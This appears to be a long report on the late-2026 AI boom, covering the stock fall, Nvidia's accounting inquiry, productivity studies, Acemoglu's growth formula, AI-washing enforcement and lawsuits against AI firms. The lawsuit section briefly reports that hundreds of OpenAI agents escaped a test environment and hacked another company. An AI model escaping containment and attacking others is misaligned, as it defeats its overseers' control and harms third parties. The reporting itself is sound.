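Croucher thinks the fall reflects investors' judgement of how companies finance AI, not of the technology. Investors' worries before the fall lend this some support. The Fed surveyed 23 people at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms in September and October, and 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. According to 潇湘 (2026), in *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀*, the Fed's October minutes record that almost all participants discussed the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint. Most also pointed to the rapid growth of AI debt through complex and opaque structures. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech on 16 November that such opacity can make a sell-off worse, because investors don't know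 who holds the risk.

Interest rates are a simpler explanation. The American government was paying close to 5% to borrow for ten years, and the Fed was still raising rates. Higher rates reduce today's value of profits expected far in the future, and AI companies' share prices depend heavily on such profits. If investors want a return of 8% a year, $100 of profit in ten years' time is worth about $46 now. If they want 9%, it is worth about $42, or 9% less, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

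Anthropic's listing complicated matters further, because a very large share sale gives investors a new price to compare with other AI companies, and some buyers may sell other technology shares to raise the cash. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB warned the day before that a wave of large listings could signal exuberance late in a boom. Such a wave could equally mean that companies with fast-growing sales had reached the size at which they normally go public.

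The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was looking into Nvidia's accounting, according to press reports based on unnamed sources. *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008* (Dina, 2026) says the inquiry includes whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, but that Reuters and the New York Times could not establish which accounting issues were under review. Both pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country. Last year it began to assign sales to the country of a customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, and Singapore, where it had booked a large share of its revenue, disappeared from the list.

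The inquiry is at an early stage, and the SEC has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) notes that it could end without charges. The press reports don't suggest that the inquiry concerns Nvidia's investments in customers, so they give no reason to treat it as evidence that circular financing has inflated Nvidia's sales.

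Nvidia's troubles also can't explain the whole fall. If the company made up an eighth of the index, its 23% drop would account for about three of the ten percentage points. Its shares were also falling before Huang left. Dina puts the loss at $2.6 trillion over seven weeks, which means the slide began in early October. Dan Ives, an analyst and longtime optimist about technology shares, blamed a "perfect storm" that included Huang's departure, the Fed, the elections and a public backlash against data centres, and advised clients not to sell.

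On Monday 23 November, US stock futures rebounded sharply and Nvidia's shares soared after the board brought Huang back. The recovery suggests that part of the previous week's selling was driven by worry about Nvidia's management. By 1 December, Nvidia was on stage in Washington promoting data centres that customers could build in 14 days.

A fall in share prices mainly hurts shareholders, but it becomes more serious for the infrastructure sellers if lenders also lose confidence. Neoclouds that can't borrow can't buy chips, and Nvidia may have to cover rent it has guaranteed for customers that can't pay. In July nearly all of the guarantees were for OpenAI's Ohio site, so Nvidia's exposure probably depends more on whether OpenAI's revenue, flat since late September, starts rising again than on one week's share prices.

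## What AI has done to productivity so far

Customers will keep paying for AI infrastructure only if AI lets them produce more than they could without it. Researchers have found that AI saves a lot of time on many tasks, but companies gain less than those savings would suggest. AI's effect is still hard to separate from other influences in national productivity statistics.

A large gain on one task can become a small gain for the whole company. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs to write code. If writing code takes a third of the week, the programmer saves a sixth of the week. If programmers make up 30% of the company's staff, the company saves 5% of its working hours. If the programmers spend those hours on features customers don't want, sales don't rise.

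### Experiments on single tasks

Two early studies set expectations for AI's effect on productivity. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals, such as marketers and consultants, short writing tasks and let a random half of them use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took about 40% less time, and graders gave its work better marks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied real work at a software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare staff who had it with those still waiting. Across about 5,200 workers, the assistant raised problems solved per hour by roughly 15%, with the largest gains among new workers and very little among the most experienced.

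A 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed experienced developers down, although most people had expected even larger gains in programming. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to a follow-up (METR, 2026), the tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and the data were compatible with anything from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them time. Their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average, which is a good reason to distrust the surveys of managers that sellers commission.

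METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with better tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect. But METR thinks the true gains were larger, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. The trial could no longer measure AI's effect properly, partly because developers had come to rely on it.

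Speed is also a poor measure of value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day has saved a day only if the chart was worth a day's work. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but reported only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

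The newest tools are stronger. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and asked language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more on 8% of working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

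### A company that ordered its programmers to double their output

Experiments on tasks last hours or weeks, but companies want to know what happens over a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is added.

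The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed in that time, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use AI brought a gain of about 12%, and most of the rest came with continued use. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically firm. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute AI's growing effect to changes over time that are unrelated to AI.

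The public target does not seem to have led developers to split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers produced 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. AI helped much more in projects started since 2022 than in older code (44% versus 12%), similar to how electric motors helped new factories more than old ones.

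The faster output left reviewers with more work. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of changes, down from about 39%, and most of the extra reviews they did were approvals without comment. The flat reversal rate is less reassuring than it looks, because people checked a smaller share of the changes and some mistakes take years to cause trouble. Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

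The company's spending on Claude Code, its main programming tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer rose only 1.7-fold over those months, so the cost of tokens per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The AI was probably still a good purchase. Suppose a developer costs the company $15,000 a month. At 21.2 pull requests a month, each one costs about $710. If AI multiplies output by 1.46, the developer completes 31 for a total of $15,856, or about $510 each, a saving of 28%. That is consistent with Nvidia's claims about its customers, such as a gain of at least 30% among Salesforce's engineers. However, He and colleagues chose an unusually favourable company, which put no limits on AI spending, and they think its results are closer to the most an employer can expect than to the average.

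### From code to software that people use

More pull requests are useful only if they lead to better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

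| What they measured | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with "weak links". A release requires code, but it also requires people to decide what to build and then to review, test and launch it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. An elasticity well below 1 means that a company can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

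The standard formula for this kind of production, with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Output rises by 26% with ten times as much code, and by about the same with unlimited code. The equal weights are invented for simplicity, and the full model has several stages, but this example shows why a 17-fold increase in code can lead to a 30% increase in releases.

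The gain shrank again when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues found that developers have published more new apps since mid-2025 across Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge, particularly for Apple devices. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share of them never reached even a modest number of users. Either the extra apps are poor or users need time to discover them, and the data don't show which.

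These results leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where many of the gains may be. A release with twice as many improvements also counts as one release. And the formula's limit on output holds only while humans do the later steps. He and colleagues watched one company hand most of its reviewing to AI within months, so the weak links can change quickly. If the AI reviewers are good enough, releases should start to catch up with code.

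### Other companies and workers

Outside software, the best evidence on workers comes from Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly help, including accountants, teachers and journalists. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbots also created some new work, such as checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

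The 40% in Noy and Zhang's experiment and the 3% in Denmark differ partly because Noy and Zhang picked tasks that suit a chatbot, while a teacher's week is mostly lessons, meetings and marking. The Danish workers were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could not carry out long jobs on their own. The Danish result shows how little that generation of AI changed, but it is a weak guide to what agents are doing now.

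Official surveys also differ widely on how many companies use AI. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks, and about 18% reported using AI at the end of 2025. The figure had been about 10% earlier that autumn, before the Bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any part of the business. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Use among workers is higher, partly because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people, and partly because some workers use it without their employer's involvement. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 37% of American workers used generative AI at work in August 2025. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal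 Reserve Board, find that adoption was still rising this summer but that most firms used AI only lightly.

The statistic that critics of AI quote most often comes from Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops ways for AI agents to work together. In July 2025 it claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, based on 52 interviews, 153 responses from senior leaders at conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. Of the organisations NANDA counted, 60% had looked into specialised AI tools for their business, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into full use with measurable benefits.

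The 95% therefore includes organisations that had never tried such a tool. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, which is a respectable rate for new business software. By NANDA's count, about 40% of organisations had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use. It also looked for benefits only about six months after a pilot, when companies in the productivity J-curve are still paying to reorganise. NANDA, like AI's enthusiasts, may also have had something to sell, since it blamed the failures partly on tools that don't learn or remember and recommended the kind of agents it works on.

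Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found more believable evidence for the same point in a much larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the executives' firms used AI, but more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers are also guesses, but they come from a broad sample of firms and are hard to reconcile with the average return of $3.70 per dollar in the survey that Microsoft commissioned. Both surveys could be right if a minority of firms gain a lot and the rest have barely started.

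### American productivity in 2026

American productivity figures have improved, and one might expect AI executives to claim some of the credit. The table shows growth in output per hour outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December.

| Period | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
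| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but a month earlier the Bureau had put it at 3.6%. That revision is larger than most estimates of what AI adds in a year, so a single quarter can't show how much AI has contributed. By the yearly figure, which is more useful, productivity is growing clearly faster than in the 2010s and at about its average rate since 1947. The improvement began before AI agents, and the Bureau dates the current cycle from three years before ChatGPT.

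Some of the causes of higher productivity have nothing to do with AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that stricter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 people each produce $80 an hour and ten produce $30, an average of $75. If five of the ten leave, the average rises to $77.40, although nobody has become more productive. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter. Successful AI would produce strong output with little hiring, but having fewer available workers would also hold down hiring.

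The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares labour productivity with total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment workers use. Since 2022, labour productivity has grown well, but total factor productivity has grown only modestly. Companies have given workers more equipment, but there is less sign that they have found better ways to use it. As of late 2025, a statistical model put the chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, before the computer boom became obvious, so the current gap is compatible with a boom that has just begun.

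*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, found that industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth. But a small number of industries accounted for most of the national improvement, and AI use explained little of it. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the exposed industries may have always grown faster. A widening gap between the groups would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the past year, so the new industrial revolution Huang describes has not yet raised productivity in ordinary factories.

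### Growth from building and growth from using

AI can raise economic growth before anyone uses it, because new data centres count as investment. Ian Buck's claim that building them accounts for a quarter of American growth this year is plausible. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Soto and colleagues that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter, or about a third.

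Estimates of this effect vary widely, mainly because economists disagree about which spending to count and how to treat imports. If a company spends $100 on a server and $80 of that goes to imported parts, investment rises by $100 and imports by $80, so American output rises by only $20.

| Who made the estimate | Period | AI investment's contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half of 2025 | about 90% of all growth |
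| St. Louis Fed | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 points |
| Oliver Allen, Pantheon | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 points of 2.5 |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points before imports, 0.14 after |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points after imports |

Furman's figure comes from The Economist's article, the St. Louis Fed's from CFO Dive, and Allen's from an interview with Fortune (2026). Accounting for imports removed four fifths of the effect in the fourth-quarter figures. Business Report's *US GDP growth slows to 1.5% in second quarter* (2026) describes another quarter in which imports of AI equipment surged.

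None of this is evidence that AI makes anyone more productive, and data centre construction can even distort the productivity figures. *Higher U.S. Productivity Growth* points out that this construction raises output per hour by itself, because it takes a lot of capital and relatively little labour.

Growth from building AI infrastructure also depends on spending rising every year. If the four biggest spenders go from $730 billion this year to $1 trillion next year, the extra $270 billion adds to growth, minus whatever goes to imports. If they spend $1 trillion again the year after, the contribution falls to zero, even though they are building as much as before. Growth from using AI would continue after construction levelled off, and sellers need that kind of growth to justify what their customers have paid.

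### Acemoglu's formula

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize that year, published a simple way to estimate how much growth the use of AI could bring. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* applies a standard result in economics, Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.1% more productive. So:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × cost saving on those tasks

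Acemoglu filled in the numbers as follows:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the American economy, measured by its value.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of that work within ten years. 19.9% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost on those tasks. This is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40% and the 14% in an early version of the customer-support study.
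4. Labour is a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the total cost would fall by 14.4%.
5. 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He lowered this to 0.53% because he expected later uses of AI to involve harder tasks than the ones in the experiments. He expected total output to rise by about 1% over the decade, including the effect of extra investment.

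The 27% has held up well. In the example based on He and colleagues' study, AI cut the cost of a pull request by 28% after token costs. The 23% has held up much less well. It came from research on computer vision, where a company often had to pay for its own system. Any company can now rent a general model within minutes. The 19.9% also reflects what researchers in 2023 thought language models could help with, before agents could work alone for a day.

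The next table uses Acemoglu's formula and labour share but changes the other two inputs. The 50% saving corresponds to the top of the range in METR's survey, where workers said AI doubled the value of their work.

| Assumptions | Share of tasks | Labour saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| AI becomes profitable for all the exposed tasks | 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% |
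| The same, with workers' own estimate of the saving | 19.9% | 50% | 5.3% |
| AI affects half of all tasks | 50% | 50% | 13% |

Data on actual use also suggest that Acemoglu's estimate was too low. If the 37% of American workers who used generative AI last year saved 3% of their time, as the Danish workers reported, the country saved about 1.1% of its working hours. With his labour share, that is a productivity gain of 0.6%. This is nearly his forecast for the whole decade, reached in less than three years and with older tools. The calculation assumes that people spent the saved time working, which some surely did not.

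Forecasters in 2026 mostly give higher figures. According to the Canadian bank BMO, private-sector economists typically expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, or 1% to 3% over a decade. Anthropic's researchers estimated 1.8 points a year in November 2025, then reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026 after allowing for tasks at which its model fails. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, but cutting its own forecast by a third or more suggests that sales were not its only concern. An extra point a year would roughly match the computer boom of the late 1990s. That would be a very large change, but much smaller than "more profound than electricity" implies.

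The formula can understate AI's effect because it counts only savings on existing work and leaves out new products, new kinds of job and scientific discoveries. If AI speeds up research as much as it has sped up mathematics, the calculation would miss the largest benefits. The formula can also overstate the effect because it assumes that the rest of the economy can make use of cheaper tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the gain in writing code disappeared before release. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for fairly small changes. If AI comes to outperform experts at nearly all tasks, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may before 2028, neither Acemoglu's inputs nor his method will be of much use.

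### Who gets the gains

Workers have received little of the recent gain in productivity. Output per hour rose 2.4% over the past year, while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 0.7%. The share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) also reports that pay has lagged. AI can't be the main cause, since the workers' share has been falling for more than two decades. But the Danish study found a similar pattern among AI users, whose earnings rose by only 3% to 7% of the value of the time they saved. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is affecting young workers mainly by reducing hiring, which doesn't show up in the pay of people who already have jobs.

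Profit per unit of output at American companies outside finance rose 18.7% over the year. That figure includes Nvidia and the cloud companies, so some of the increase is profit for AI infrastructure sellers rather than their customers.

Users get benefits that national statistics mostly leave out. Someone who gets useful medical or legal information from a free chatbot benefits, but measured total output doesn't change. Competition between AI developers also passes some of the gains to customers through lower prices.

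The share of the gain that AI suppliers receive depends on how much of the extra work is useful. In the earlier example, the software company paid $856 a month per developer for about ten extra pull requests. At the old cost of about $710 each, those pull requests were worth about $6,900, so the AI supplier received 12% of the gain and the employer kept the rest. But in Demirer and colleagues' study, pull requests rose by 150% and releases by only 30%, a fifth as much. If only a fifth of the software company's extra work was useful, that work was worth about $1,400, and the supplier received more than 60% of the gain.

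The supplier receives the same $856 in both cases, so rising token sales are good evidence that customers expect AI to be useful but much weaker evidence of how useful it has been. The company in the study was spending 20 times as much on tokens as it had nine months earlier, and it had set no limit. Finance departments will presumably want to know which calculation applies to them before they allow a similar increase.

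## How claims about AI affect investors, courts and the public

Forecasts about a technology can change what happens because people act on them. Investors who believe AI will remake the economy fund its development, and regulators can sue companies that lie about their AI.

### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology shape its development. In 1993, Harro van Lente described how someone promises that a technology will achieve something, other people make plans around the promise, and engineers then feel obliged to deliver it. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a review that van Lente co-wrote, argues that shared expectations steer research and attract investment. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) add that promises matter most before a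 product reaches the market, when the work needs funding but nobody can yet show that the product is useful.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a prediction that influenced the industry it described. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. Chip makers came to assume that their rivals would keep to it, though no law of physics required either rate. Their equipment suppliers planned new machines for the same dates, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of the problems engineers had to solve by each year. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years for 40 years gives 2.4 billion, and Intel's largest processors in 2011 had about that many.

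Money and shared belief are not always enough to make a technology succeed. In 1982 Japan's government and computer makers began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason from stored knowledge. The government spent about $400 million, and the United States and Britain started large programmes of their own, partly out of fear of falling behind. The Japanese researchers built working machines, but few people wanted them because ordinary processors, improving at the pace of Moore's law, had made the special hardware unnecessary. In 1992 the ministry in charge offered the software to anyone for free.

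The claim that AI will become more capable resembles Moore's law, because belief in it attracts money. So far, that money has bought more computing, and more computing has produced better models. Sellers can't buy profits for their customers in the same way, but belief in a profound shift may help customers profit, because a company that expects one is more likely to retrain its staff and redesign its work. Factories gained most from electricity when they reorganised around it.

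### Share prices and talk of AI

In the late 1990s many American companies added ".com" to their names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that their shares gained about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, beyond what movements in the wider market explained. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as those with a lot, and the study found no sign that the gains faded afterwards. However, it covered a rising market. A later study by Cooper, Rau and three others found that after the crash, companies that removed ".com" from their names gained about 64% over sixty days.

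Researchers have found much smaller effects for AI. In *Verba volant, transcripta manent*, an ECB working paper, Ca' Zorzi, Manu and Lopardo (2025) used language models to measure how much S&P 500 companies discussed generative AI on earnings calls from 2014 to 2023. Each extra percentage point of this exposure was associated with a 0.26% higher excess return in the quarter. They estimate that after ChatGPT's release, exposure added an average of 2.4% a quarter to share prices, or about 10% a year. Profit forecasts rose only modestly, so investors were mostly paying more for each dollar of expected profit. For Nvidia, at least, they were right to pay more, since its quarterly revenue has risen more than sixfold since October 2023.

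*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 American companies said about AI with what they did between 2016 and mid-2024. It measured talk by how much executives discussed their company's current AI projects in prepared remarks, and action by the share of jobs that employees' résumés described as AI work. Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, but mainly because large, well-funded companies did both. When a company increased its talk, it did not hire more AI staff over the next two years, although before 2019, companies that talked more did hire more.

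Share prices rose slightly in the three days around a call with more AI talk. Companies that talked about AI without hiring for it later did worse, although the difference was statistically clear only after 270 days. Li also compared companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price with those where it depended least. After ChatGPT's release, the first group increased its AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the second, a large difference, while its AI hiring hardly changed relative to the second group's. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) cites research on Chinese AI stocks that also found investors price companies' talk about AI differently from their actions.

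Hiring is an imperfect measure of whether a company acts on its AI claims, because since 2023 companies have been able to adopt AI by renting a model. Li tried to exclude companies that said they were outsourcing, but some surely remained. The study also leaves out information and technology companies, so its results apply to the sellers' potential customers. Amazon and Alphabet are less likely to be making empty claims, because their accounts show their capital spending.

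Counting mentions of AI is also a poor way to find the companies whose fortunes depend on it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses weekly data on AI consumption to identify shares that rose and fell with it. From January 2024 to April 2026, buying the shares most sensitive to AI consumption and betting against the least sensitive earned about 0.6% a week. A similar portfolio based on how often companies mentioned AI in regulatory filings explained less than 1% of the variation in those returns.

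Executives still have good reason to mention AI. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame* reports that 65% of fourth-quarter earnings calls did so. It quotes the analyst Michael Ni, who thinks chief executives must show investors "that they are not falling behind". This is the mechanism van Lente describes, in which one company's promise becomes a requirement for its rivals. Analysts may not discount such talk, since *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) finds that they generally overreact to optimism on earnings calls and underreact to risks.

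### False claims and forecasts

AI washing means making false or inflated claims about using AI. Some journalists also use the term for companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024 against two small investment advisers, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. In two of the main cases that followed, prosecutors also brought criminal charges against the founder.

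| Company | Date | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | March 2024 | It used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments | It had not built that ability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Joonko | June 2024 | Its AI recruiting tool had many well-known customers | The founder invented customers and raised at least $21 million | Civil and criminal charges |
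| Rimar Capital | October 2024 | It traded with an AI platform | The platform did not exist as described | $310,000 in penalties |
| Presto Automation | January 2025 | Its system took drive-through orders without staff | Most orders needed human help | Settlement without a fine |
| Nate | April 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases | Contract workers did them by hand, and the founder raised over $42 million | Civil and criminal charges |

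In all these cases the SEC could compare a claim with the company's records or software. American securities law punishes untrue statements of fact that matter to investors, but not what lawyers call puffery, vague praise that no reasonable investor would rely on. "More profound than fire" fits that description because no evidence could prove it false. It is also an opinion. In 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A speaker can still be liable for stating an opinion dishonestly or for hiding facts that undermine it.

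A 1995 law gives forecasts further protection. Investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Suppose an executive says she expects $1 trillion of orders and that customers have already signed for half. The $1 trillion is a forecast, but the claim about signed orders is a statement of fact, and she could be liable if it were false. The protection doesn't cover forecasts made in a company's first public share sale, which may be one reason Anthropic warned investors so bluntly in its filing.

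In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had not told investors how much cryptocurrency miners had contributed to growth in its sales of gaming chips. Investors also sued over similar complaints, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal, which allowed their case to continue. An infrastructure seller's riskiest statements are therefore probably those about who is buying its products and why, rather than those about how AI will change society.

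### Leaders' own warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes company leaders at length, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. It also cites Anthropic's share filing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

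In an AI washing case, the regulator argues that a company's claims are false, but here the plaintiffs agree with the companies' warnings, writing that "Defendants are not wrong". If the companies' lawyers call the warnings exaggerated, investors and legislators will wonder why the executives made them, but if the lawyers accept the warnings, they have to show that the companies can manage the danger. Companies list risks in share filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, and the plaintiffs cite one of those lists to support their case.

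The warnings alone probably won't win the case. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful and unfair business practices, and the plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or property of the community. A prediction is weak evidence of a nuisance today, so the plaintiffs also describe recent incidents, such as one in July when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property, and the plaintiffs in this case say they had to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in 2023. The remedy may be the hardest part, since a judge may well think that halting an industry is a job for legislators.

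Other plaintiffs rely on more ordinary claims of fact. Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the court to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then missed signs that its agents had escaped. A court can check that assurance against OpenAI's records, much as the SEC checked who was taking Presto's orders.

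Companies can also be sued for promising caution. In September, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes that a coordinated slowdown could harm people who pay for subscriptions. Nvidia is not a defendant in that case or the nonprofits' suit. Huang rarely warns of disaster and talks more about jobs and factories, so opponents have less to quote from him. But a court order that halted new models would still reduce his customers' need for chips.

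### What the public believes

Most Americans seem to accept that AI is powerful but not that its rapid growth is good. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which suggests that they consider it powerful.

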